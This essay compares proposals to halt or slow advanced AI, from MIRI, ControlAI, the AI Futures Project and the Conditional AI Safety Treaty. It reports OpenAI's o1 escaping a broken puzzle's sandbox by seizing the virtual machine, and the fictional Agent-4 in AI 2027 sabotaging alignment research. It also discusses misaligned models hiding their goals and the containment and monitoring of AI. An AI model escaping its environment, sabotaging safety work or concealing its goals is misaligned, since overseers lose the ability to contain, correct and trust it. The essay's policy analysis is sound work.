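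The most serious concession concerns authoritarian government. The agreement would concentrate AI hardware in a few places and give governments reasons to keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They also suggest keeping the new powers narrow, making their use transparent and dividing control among several countries.

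This reply is most persuasive to people who disagree with MIRI about alignment. It depends on comparing the agreement with a future in which someone builds a superintelligence that obeys them, which MIRI considers unlikely with present methods. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism would accept the authoritarian risk simply because they expect the alternative to be extinction.

### Objections to the plan

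MIRI's plan would restrict the freedom to investigate and publish, which scientists usually regard as essential. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. They defend this one as a practical necessity, arguing that AI will keep improving if the research continues.

Scher and colleagues point out that governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory. The United States also treated cryptography as a munition until 1996. Neither precedent is very reassuring. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the nuclear rule violates free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have decided the question. The cryptography controls ended, and strong encryption is now widely used.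 Scher and colleagues also recognise that it is a difficulty that knowledge of AI is already widespread in the private sector.

The ban would also leave individual researchers unsure which work is legal, because it depends on words such as "significantly" and "dramatically", and nobody can be sure in advance how much a new idea will improve training. The draft includes a confidential way to report accidental discoveries. But MIRI also suggests that governments consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. With penalties that severe, cautious scientists would probably avoid a good deal of lawful work.

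MIRI admits in *Why a research ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that no law can prevent scientists from thinking about better algorithms in private, and that some might share results through an underground network. But it expects the ban to slow research a lot. Slower progress would still help. If the ban reduced the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, the safe size of an unmonitored cluster would take more than ten years to shrink from 16 chips to one, instead of two and a half.

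The ban could also hinder the research that is supposed to end the halt. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, an online essay about the book's proposals, argues that safety research and capability research overlap heavily. It gives the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which may also reveal ways to improve the model. The agreement allows exceptions for safety evaluations that need large training runs, but its article on research has no such exception for alignment, though officials could approve such work case by case. Since MIRI expects the halt to last until alignment research succeeds, an explicit exemption would be an obvious improvement.

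Many people doubt that governments would sign. Scher and colleagues agree that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to do so. MIRI replies that a lack of political will often looks permanent "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could change it. In the meantime, it proposes smaller steps towards the full agreement. The possibility of such a change is a good reason to have a text ready, but MIRI's reply doesn't show how likely it is.

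Critics might find the plan too lenient because it leaves the chips in existence. A country that broke the agreement could start training at once, and others would have little time to react. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need ten years or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because people would also lose the use of existing AI. They are counting on other countries to notice a violation and stop it in time, and they admit they may not have struck the best balance.

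## ControlAI: national bans first, then international bodies

MIRI's plan starts with Washington and Beijing. ControlAI's starts with any parliament willing to legislate. *A Narrow Path*, published in October 2024, divides the work into three phases:

- Phase 0, Safety: countries pass laws and set up regulators that keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years.
- Phase 1, Stability: international bodies keep those limits from collapsing under rivalry between states or secret development by rogue groups.
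- Phase 2, Flourishing: scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence, and engineers use that knowledge to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

Phase 2 stops short of superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, an interview with ControlAI's founder, Miotti compares the current understanding of intelligence to that of temperature before thermometers. People can tell that a mouse is more intelligent than a flower, but no one can say how intelligent a model will be before training it. With a proper way to measure intelligence, governments could set a limit at a safe distance below superintelligence and let developers build up to that limit.

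The phases may overlap. At a webinar in November 2024, an audience member worried that a few states or people could entrench their power while everyone else was still working on Phase 0. According to Wood (2024), in *The Narrow Path*, the panellist Robert Whitfield replied that work on Phase 1 could begin early, as long as stopping the advance towards human-level AI came first.

ControlAI is in a hurry because it estimates that superintelligence could arrive within three to fifteen years. Miotti took the low end from forecasts such as Sam Altman's, and the high end allows for a slowdown in the gains from larger training runs. One reader who checked the introduction to *A Narrow Path* found adequate support for only about half of its factual claims, but thought some of the others were probably true.

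### Four prohibitions

The first prohibition is on superintelligence. ControlAI argues that nobody could control it, so the country that built it would lose along with everyone else. The ban would most obviously apply to a company that openly pursues superintelligence, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. ControlAI describes this as a ban on "deliberate" development, but its policy brief for legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, is stricter. The brief says AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, whatever their makers intended. A company that crossed that limit by accident would break the brief's rule but perhaps not the ban on deliberate development.

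ControlAI would also ban AI systems from improving other AI systems. Miotti's clearest example is GPT-4 helping considerably to develop GPT-5. If models can do this at machine speed, people can't follow what is happening, and government limits soon stop working. The ban covers only "found systems", ControlAI's term for systems that developers obtain through mathematical optimisation instead of writing them by hand. A programmer could still use one handwritten program to speed up another. Miotti would also allow an AI to transcribe a meeting of AI developers, and Nvidia to design chips with AI. The chip exception is generous, since faster chips also lead to more capable models. MIRI would ban research into faster chips.

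The ban on escape exists for a similar reason, since containment is useless if the AI can get out. Miotti's example is a test of OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024. OpenAI had given the model a computer security puzzle that was broken and could not be solved as intended. The model gained control of the virtual machine around the puzzle, started a new environment and found the solution there. The model never left the server, but it crossed one of the boundaries around it. ControlAI would let the regulator forbid even authorised access to outside systems if the regulator considers the scope unsafe. A company might therefore break the law by giving an agent unrestricted access to the company's own network.

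The last prohibition covers "unbounded" AI, whose abilities nobody can limit in advance. AI developers may still be discovering what a model can do a year after its release, whereas engineers calculate how much traffic a bridge will bear before they build it. A general chatbot usually isn't bounded, but a network that only reads cancer scans is, because its developers can be confident that it won't hack anything. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, is also bounded.

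These rules apply to models of every size. Under ControlAI's brief, the regulator could punish a violation by withdrawing the developer's licences, deleting the system or bringing criminal charges.

### Proof before a system runs

To satisfy the rule on unbounded AI, a developer needs a safety case, a structured argument that the system will not use any capability of concern. These capabilities include helping people make biological weapons and revealing nuclear secrets. The burden of proof is on the developer rather than the regulator, just as the builder of a nuclear plant must show that heavy rain will not cause an explosion.

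Miotti would let developers choose the method. One developer might examine the inside of the model. Another might show that the model has never seen any chemistry and therefore can't explain how to make a nerve agent. But Miotti adds that the model must not have worked out the chemistry from the rest of its training, which would be far harder to prove than the absence of chemistry textbooks.

But nobody has made such an argument for a general-purpose model. *Safety Cases* (2024) criticized earlier proposals, including a California bill, for demanding evidence of safety without explaining what it should look like, and set out to fill that gap. Miotti concedes that no such argument exists for present systems. He thinks developers could in principle bound a general system, at least below the level of a "God-like AI", but says that it "just hasn't been done".

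If so, a strict regulator would have to ban every general-purpose model, including small ones, which is a much broader halt than ControlAI advertises. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that ControlAI opposes only superintelligence, and that even without it AI would automate the vast majority of labour at current rates. It is unclear which systems would do that work if general models were illegal. A lenient regulator could accept ordinary test results as a safety case, but then the rule would add little to the testing companies already do. The plan's severity depends largely on how much proof the regulator requires, which ControlAI does not specify.

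### The licences

Developers of the largest models would also need permission to train them. ControlAI proposes three licences:

| Licence | Who needs it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | A plan for reducing risks, with shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Track the hardware and know the customers |
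| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Approval is automatic unless capabilities rise significantly |

ControlAI's plan would require a company to apply for a training licence at 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure at which PauseAI's ban would start. The threshold for data centres equals about 100 H100s. At 40% of full speed, those chips would take almost eight years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company could not realistically use an unlicensed data centre to hide a run that needed a training licence. But if training methods improve threefold each year, after two years the same data centre could produce an equally capable model in about 320 days. An expert board could change the thresholds and order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

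ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) adapts the scheme for the United States. Commissioners from both parties would run the regulator, and fees from the companies it oversees could fund it. Anyone applying to build on a licensed model would have to declare what their system is for and which industry would use it. This is meant to stop companies from getting approval for one narrow use and then selling the system for other uses.

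An older critique, *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argues that licensing would work for a few years at most, until falling training costs let in more developers than anyone could police. It also argues that governments would need extraordinary powers to enforce the rules, and that the barriers to entry would benefit a few large companies. On enforcement, Miotti replies that the alternative leads to more surveillance. He argues that if dangerous AI spreads to every home, governments will have to watch every home, whereas controls on a few large data centres would not affect most people's privacy. He adds that people already accept being forbidden to build a nuclear weapon in the backyard. His reply does not address the advantage to large companies, and *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025) also found the licensing scheme inequitable.

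### Why not just limit the size of training runs?

A plain limit on training compute would be much simpler. Miotti calls compute the best available proxy for capability, but he would not rely on it alone. In 2022, developers learned from the Chinchilla scaling laws how to better balance model size and training data, and they got far better models from the same compute. A training limit also doesn't cover the compute that models such as o1 use while answering. PauseAI's plan has the same gap.

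The gap would widen over ControlAI's twenty years. If the compute needed for a given result fell threefold each year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only about 1.7 × 10²⁰ after ten years, which a single H100 could finish in five days. A limit low enough to stop that run would also cover much ordinary computing. Even if progress slows under a halt, the calculation shows why ControlAI wants rules based on what a system does.

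ControlAI also proposes a test to catch powerful models that needed little compute. The regulator would compare an AI system with remote workers, and a system that outperformed them would count as having crossed the compute threshold. Miotti admits the first versions would be rough.

The test can only be run on a finished model, a weakness that led MIRI to choose a compute limit instead. Miotti says that an AI as generally capable as a human is already in "danger territory" because it could do AI research, so the test would give a warning at about the point where he thinks the danger starts. The compute licence is partly meant to give an earlier warning, but it would give none for a model that stays under the compute threshold.

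### A coding agent that speeds up AI research

Suppose a company sells an agent that writes and tests software. Its makers did not design it for AI research, but an AI laboratory uses it to write training code and finishes its next model months early. A simple training limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would not affect the agent if it took less than that to train. ControlAI's ban on AI improving AI might affect it, because both the agent and the new model are found systems.

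The interviewer asked Miotti about almost this case, an OpenAI researcher who uses a language model's code to improve the company's systems. Miotti described a spectrum rather than answering yes or no, with the danger growing as people delegate more of the work to a machine they don't understand. He said companies should have protocols against full self-improvement and teach their staff about the danger, and courts would decide borderline cases. He also observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their own models to speed up their engineers. That was in 2024, and coding agents have improved greatly since.

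The brief's wording, that AI systems should not "improve or develop other AI systems", is stricter than Miotti's answer. Read literally, it would forbid an agent from fixing one bug in a training program. Miotti's standard of considerable help would allow the fix, but an engineer would still not know whether a 10% or 50% gain in speed was legal.

It is also unclear who would be breaking the law. An agent that is legal at a bank might be illegal at an AI laboratory, and its seller may not know how customers use it. The seller would still need a safety case. If AI research counted as a capability of concern, the seller would have to show that an agent good at programming could not write machine-learning software. The seller might have to train the agent to refuse such work, or turn away AI companies as customers.

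In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one reader predicted that the ban would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. The authors answered that the definition of found systems limits the ban to a very small subset of AI activity. Another reader then asked whether the definition covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. It does, because optimisation sets the weights of all of them. The definition excludes handwritten software, but it still covers the coding agents that companies sell.

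Giftson T, who reviewed the plan's six policies for a June 2025 policy sprint, likewise found vague definitions and said the rules on capabilities were not technically sound. Miotti is right that any law has unclear cases and that courts usually resolve them, but courts take years and rule after the event. ControlAI wants this ban because an intelligence explosion could move too fast for people to follow, so the ban would need to be clearer than most laws.

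### Taking the bans to legislators

ControlAI's campaign method is the Direct Institutional Plan. Campaigners design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then brief everyone involved in the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and ask them to take a position. ControlAI invites any citizen or organisation to use the method independently.

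ControlAI first tried the method on British lawmakers. In less than three months, more than 20 members of the two Houses publicly supported the campaign, over a third of those it had briefed. That is a high rate for such a drastic message, although politicians who agree to a briefing on extinction risk are probably more open to the idea than their colleagues. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban.

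On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* in Parliament, using a procedure that lets a backbencher speak briefly in favour of a proposed law. Sobel's bill would make it illegal to build, release or run a superintelligence in the United Kingdom. It would also let the authorities monitor and restrict work that might lead to one. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government refused and called the bill the wrong approach. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November.

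Seventy signatures amount to about one in twenty members of the two Houses. Bills like Sobel's very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, because Parliament gives them so little time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often use such bills to raise awareness. ControlAI has been good at raising awareness, but it has not yet persuaded the government, whose support it would need to pass the ban.

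ControlAI has achieved less in the United States. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, it proposed the licences and prohibitions as a way to keep "America in control", with an international deal to follow. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

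Like ControlAI's plan, the bill combines a ban with a licensing regime, but this does not mean ControlAI influenced it. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The first criterion is close to ControlAI's brief, and the second is closer to MIRI's draft agreement. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

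## AI 2027 and AI 2040: slowdown plans written as scenarios

The AI Futures Project writes stories, and readers have to infer the rules from the plot. ControlAI and MIRI wrote out their rules but left readers to imagine what would happen once governments tried to enforce them. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review of the newer story, describes it as "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty".

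### What a story can test

A treaty text sets out what each government must do, but it need not explain why a president would sign it or how many chips there will be if the deal later breaks down. A scenario writer has to decide these things because later events in the story depend on them. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post, the AI Futures Project argues that most other plans are too abstract to judge. It says that because these plans are meant to fit many possible futures, nobody has worked through the trade-offs in even one, so contradictions can go unnoticed.

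Plan A's strangest feature, the location of its new data centres, shows what writing a plan as a scenario can turn up. The plan calls for many of them, partly to help with alignment research, and the scenario has to cover what happens to them if the deal collapses. In the story, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, so that each country's hardware is within its rival's reach.

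A story follows only one path, and it can be hard to tell which parts are proposals and which are just story detail. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of the plan, made this complaint. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopeful assumptions from the realistic ones.

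*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was a forecast, while the AI Futures Project calls its other scenario, Plan A, "a recommendation, not a prediction". *AI 2027* aimed for "predictive accuracy" and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

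### The slowdown in AI 2027

*AI 2027* has two endings that branch from the same crisis. By September 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has a model called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain's researchers learn that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when random noise disrupts its thinking, which suggests that it has been sabotaging those tasks. In October a whistleblower gives their memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. In one ending OpenBrain continues at full speed, and in the other the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, although a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

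The slowdown ending of AI 2027 slows AI development very little compared with the other plans. OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, catches the copies contradicting each other and shuts the model down. It then builds a replacement, Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 still makes AI research 20 times faster than it would be without AI, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about four months later than in the racing ending (December 2027).

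The United States also makes the decision alone. In December 2027, diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but the American and Chinese governments agree on nothing. Meanwhile, the President has used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. There is no treaty until July 2028, when the American and Chinese superintelligences negotiate one and the Chinese system secretly betrays its own government.

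Power ends up with the Oversight Committee, which by then has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. All members can read the logs of every conversation with the AI, so that none of them can use it to plot against the others. AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee eventually hands control to Congress or keeps it for good, and presents both outcomes as plausible.

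The AI Futures Project did not endorse the slowdown ending of AI 2027. It thought slowing down was better than racing, but disagreed with many of the characters' decisions and said the ending relied on optimistic assumptions about alignment. It described the ending as muddling through, with luck and with virtuous people winning the power struggles, and said OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be aiming for something like it. Plan A, in AI 2040, starts the slowdown earlier, brings China in from the beginning, opens the research to the public and spreads the technology among many companies.

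### From crisis to deal

Plan A starts from much the same situation as *AI 2027*, with an intelligence explosion approaching. According to Astral Codex Ten, America makes only good choices this time, while other countries behave normally and cheat when it benefits them.

By the late 2020s, a series of alarming new models has convinced the US government that events are getting out of control. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new administration has to choose a course. Mowshowitz lists five options:

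| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Makes a deal with China to slow down together |
| B | Sabotages rival projects to gain time |
| C | Uses up its lead over China to work on safety |
| D | Races to superintelligence |
| S | Shuts frontier development down |

Plan C is roughly the path of *AI 2027*. Plan D is more or less what the world is doing now.

The president in the story chooses Plan A and proposes a joint system of regulation to China. Astral Codex Ten says China might accept because its leaders have similar worries about the speed of change, and because they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Both countries then declare where their AI chips are, and the whole world stops training new models for a time. In *Executive summary*, an unofficial digest of the scenario, hardlyworking1 expects inspectors to check this by confirming that data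 centres are only running finished models. Training resumes after long negotiations.

From then on, each country regulates its own companies and the others can check that it does. The two governments control the supply of new chips and move almost all the old ones to data centres that the other side can audit. Other countries join with less say in the rules. In return they get data centres on their territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth.

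Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, imagines a less formal arrangement than MIRI's agreement. In the July 2026 interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, he compares it to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, planning the next steps together. He points out that the wartime allies did this without trusting each other, and that the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project throughout.

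### The four principles

The deal is meant mainly to buy time. Governments would forbid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, so that AI keeps improving every year but at a more ordinary speed. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that this could spread development over a decade or so instead of a single year. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough because some failures stay hidden. A capable model with the wrong goals might realise this and hide it until it no longer needs to, so researchers cannot simply test for the problem and fix it. He expects that they will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes start again with a different design.

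Under the second principle, total research transparency, companies would publish how they train their models and what goes on in their research clusters, but customers' conversations would stay private. Outsiders could then spot dangerous practices and see what values a company was putting into its AI. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up the appeal in its subtitle, "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". The weights of the best models would remain secret, because a covert project could use them and anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model.

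MIRI would do almost the opposite and forbid people to publish better training methods. A critic in the AI Futures Project's online discussion agreed with MIRI, arguing that AI has advanced largely because researchers published their discoveries, as Google did with the Transformer. Another participant asked what would happen if only the US and Chinese governments knew an efficient recipe for superintelligence, since each could run it without the other's knowledge. The project was open to tougher restrictions if there was enough political will, but it feared that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks.

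Compulsory publication is also supposed to slow research, since a company has less reason to pay for discoveries it must give away. That effect may be weak, because researchers like to publish and whoever uses a new method first still has a head start. Romeo Dean, who also co-wrote the plan, has conceded that most of the slowing would have to come from regulators.

The third principle, wide diffusion, follows largely from the first two. If the leaders wait and publish their methods, other companies and countries can catch up. Kokotajlo doesn't want a few chief executives, or one president, to control all the most capable AI. He also complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and says it would be much better for everyone if they automated those last.

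The fourth principle, reversibility, deals with hardware overhang, which is also a problem for PauseAI's plan. If the deal failed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute. The plan is meant to return the world to roughly where it stood before the deal, through a method called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces move to seize China's data centres in Canada, and China destroys the chips to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, China moves to seize American data centres, and the United States destroys the chips. The host countries receive payments, jobs and a share in the new economy. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz still can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if Canada was chosen because the United States could easily attack it.

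### The rising ceiling, the pause and the handover

In the early 2030s, companies start training more capable models again, below a ceiling that the United States and China raise at the same time and the same rate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek all stay in business, and people everywhere can use the results.

Few people would experience this as a slowdown. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. The government supports the rest with a citizen's dividend, which Astral Codex Ten puts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for rapidly falling prices. Governments eventually limit growth to one doubling a year, because uneven growth could start another arms race. If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size, and America's grew by 150% a year while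 China's grew by 100%, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years.

Most economists expect growth to continue at about 3% a year, and several reviewers who like the plan find its economics too optimistic. Mowshowitz thinks this hardly affects the recommendations. It could affect political support for the plan, though, because AI companies and voters would have to accept drastic restrictions, and a dividend of that size is one of the best things the plan can offer voters in return.

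In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the limit on AI capabilities at "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning systems that match the best human experts but are cheaper and faster. During the pause, safety depends mainly on containing these systems in guarded data centres and monitoring what they do.

The AI systems then work on alignment, which is the main purpose of the pause. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve it in ten years. He thinks a billion AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years if they were honest and helpful. If they fail, the pause can continue indefinitely.

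Nate Soares of MIRI expects this stage to go wrong because people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on a wrong answer and press ahead. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down.

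If the research succeeds, governments hand some of their powers to AI around 2040. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander distinguishes a state's sovereignty from its everyday policy. People would still run policy, but an aligned AI would, for instance, control the nuclear missiles and refuse an order to launch them as part of a coup. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, mostly to keep the story moving. Alexander says that if the AI systems wanted to wait until 2100 to be sure, people should let them. Ngo and the plan's authors would prefer a slower handover than the one in the story.

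The AI systems would also need sound judgement on moral questions, because in the epilogue they help plan humanity's future in space. A reader asked how they would acquire that judgement, since superintelligence might not bring it automatically. The AI Futures Project agreed this was a big concern and wished it had considered the question more carefully.

### Why algorithms slow while compute grows

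Unlike MIRI's agreement, Plan A holds back algorithms but lets compute grow enormously, mainly because of the threat of covert projects. A hidden cluster stays roughly the same size while the legal ones expand, so it falls further behind. But a better algorithm can leak and help the hidden cluster too.

Growth through compute may also be safer. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, explains in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that developers can make AI more capable by running very large models that reason in readable text, or smaller models that reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't follow. With enough chips, developers can put off using neuralese until they have better AI to help them understand it.

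Davidson's title refers to the downside of this choice. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. A country could speed it up further by using the algorithms that regulators had banned, since everyone would already have read about them.

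The plan relies on Mutually Assured Compute Destruction to prevent this, and Davidson's greatest doubt is whether anyone would go through with it. If the United States broke the deal, China could trigger the destruction and lose its own data centres too, or it could keep them and join the race. To stop the United States from quickly rebuilding, China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, and it would expect the same in return, which would wipe out most of both economies. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here deter each side from enforcing the deal. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, which is in tension with the plan's aim of keeping people in control of AI.

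He leans towards the opposite approach, starting with a ban on new compute and slow progress through algorithms. Governments could add chips later if that went badly, but would find it very hard to destroy chips that had become valuable. He is unsure which approach is safer and thinks the plan's authors are too.

In the AI Futures Project's discussion, another critic doubts that regulating algorithms could do more than halve the speed of progress. In his scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a data method that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become more intelligent. The American regulator has only 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. A month later there are signs that the method makes models more inclined to scheme,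 and the President has to persuade other world leaders to give up a popular improvement because of an obscure test score. The critic would rather trust governments to control chips and factories, which are physical objects.

### Plan S and Plan A*

One participant in the discussion describes a variant called Plan A*, which addresses that doubt by relying on limits to compute while keeping much of Plan A. Algorithms would still improve, but much more slowly, because researchers would have few chips for experiments. The participant thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The project accepts in *Additional research for Plan A* that such a version would be easier to enforce than its own.

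Plan S goes further and stops frontier AI from becoming more capable. In the best versions, in the project team's view, governments first halt development, then spend several years working out how to resume it safely. The scenario, as hardlyworking1 quotes it, recommends Plan S to readers who expect the deal to hold and think that more capable AI would add little to safety early on, and Plan A to those who expect the deal to be fragile and think that more capable AI would help. The team leans towards Plan A because it fears a shutdown would collapse within a decade or so, but it has said that Plan S "might even be better".

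The critic who doubted the limits on algorithms proposed a stronger version of Plan S, in which governments would destroy chips and chip factories, a step Scher and colleagues decided against. He thinks recovery would take 10 to 20 years, giving countries time to revive a failed deal. The project called his proposal plausibly as good as Plan A or better. Its main worry was that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips might become the most powerful in the world, whereas under Plan A it would be insignificant beside the huge legal data centres. The critic replied that spies would probably find the cluster and other countries would bomb it.

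Another reader wanted to use the extra time to enhance human intelligence, which PauseAI has also suggested. The project answered that raising the intelligence of a whole population would take at least 40 years. It added that many people racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent, so enhancement might only speed up the race.

### The odds

The authors give a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it. If they do, Kokotajlo still puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". These figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. He considers every alternative worse, and he does not expect people to solve the problems in time.

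A 15% risk of catastrophe is higher than the 10% risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues call intolerable. Kokotajlo would accept it because he compares Plan A with a race in which he thinks AI would more likely than not turn against people. A government that believed a full halt could last would have little reason to accept that risk.

The timetable is tight as well. In the story, the deal begins about a year before AI can automate coding, and *Additional research for Plan A* warns that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins later. Kokotajlo's median date for the complete automation of AI research is the end of 2028, which implies about an even chance that it happens before the next president takes office.

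### A wise president and private companies

The scenario assumes a president wise enough to make the deal, and Alexander describes America's foresight in the story as "narrative fiat". A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* asked how the real government was supposed to change. The project replied that Plan A "probably won't happen", for this reason, and that it favours pitching the plan to the Trump administration and to any later one. Kokotajlo, who has since come to favour American regulation before a deal with China, thinks it is worth recommending a good policy even to people who will probably ignore it. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, argues that even a partial or badly executed version would help.

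These replies justify publishing the plan, but they don't explain how a government would come to adopt it. *AI 2040* predicts fierce opposition from the leading AI companies and says little about how to overcome it. The terms would also be hard for Washington to accept. By Davidson's figures, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the concessions that would attract China are also the most likely to make the deal unacceptable to the United States. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

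The story also leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies, which an American government might well attempt. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the companies are unpopular and the Defense Production Act already exists, so a candidate could outdo everyone else in the 2028 election by promising a takeover. The reader also doubted that a government worried enough about superintelligence to make a deal with China would leave it in private hands.

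The project's principles provide a good reason not to recommend nationalisation, since a takeover could give a single president the control over AI that wide diffusion is meant to prevent. But that doesn't make nationalisation any less likely. In the project's own forecast, *AI 2027*, the President takes control of the industry with the help of the same law. The project admits in *Additional research for Plan A* that it is especially uncertain about American governance, which lies further outside its expertise.

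## Two other designs: a treaty triggered by tests and a fixed limit on computing

All four main plans would restrict AI before anyone has shown that a particular model is out of control. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, companies would keep developing more capable AI while public inspectors tested it, and a pause would begin only if the inspectors judged the risk unacceptable. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed the idea in Time in November 2024, and Scholefield, Barten and colleagues worked out the details in March 2025.

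### How the trigger would work

Barten proposed the treaty as an alternative for people who find PauseAI's demand too drastic. Human-level AI may still be a long way off, he argued, and many politicians will not give up the benefits of AI in the meantime. But another breakthrough like the Transformer might bring it within a few months of training, so the rules have to be in place beforehand. He borrowed the mechanism from Hinton, Bengio and others, who had proposed "if-then commitments", promises that take effect if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous ability.

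The treaty would work in four steps:

1. Public AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, set a training threshold and decide how to count the compute.
2. Developers above the threshold let the institutes test their models during training, at intervals the institutes approve. For the most sensitive tests, inspectors can examine a model's weights and train it further.
3. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security, its procedures for managing risk and whether its staff take safety seriously.
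4. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, through loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, governments make the developer stop work on it.

The rules would cover military as well as civilian AI, with no exemption for an international laboratory.

Scholefield and colleagues give no figure for the threshold, which was probably wise. An institute that had copied the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in Biden's executive order would have missed much of the frontier in 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released that year took less than that to train, many of them far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

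The two versions of the treaty differ on what countries must halt. In Barten's article, they would halt all potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping control. The later paper only requires governments to pause development of the model that failed inspection. This is a much smaller step, because work on a rival's model built by the same methods could continue until that model was inspected. The paper has no rule for ending a pause.

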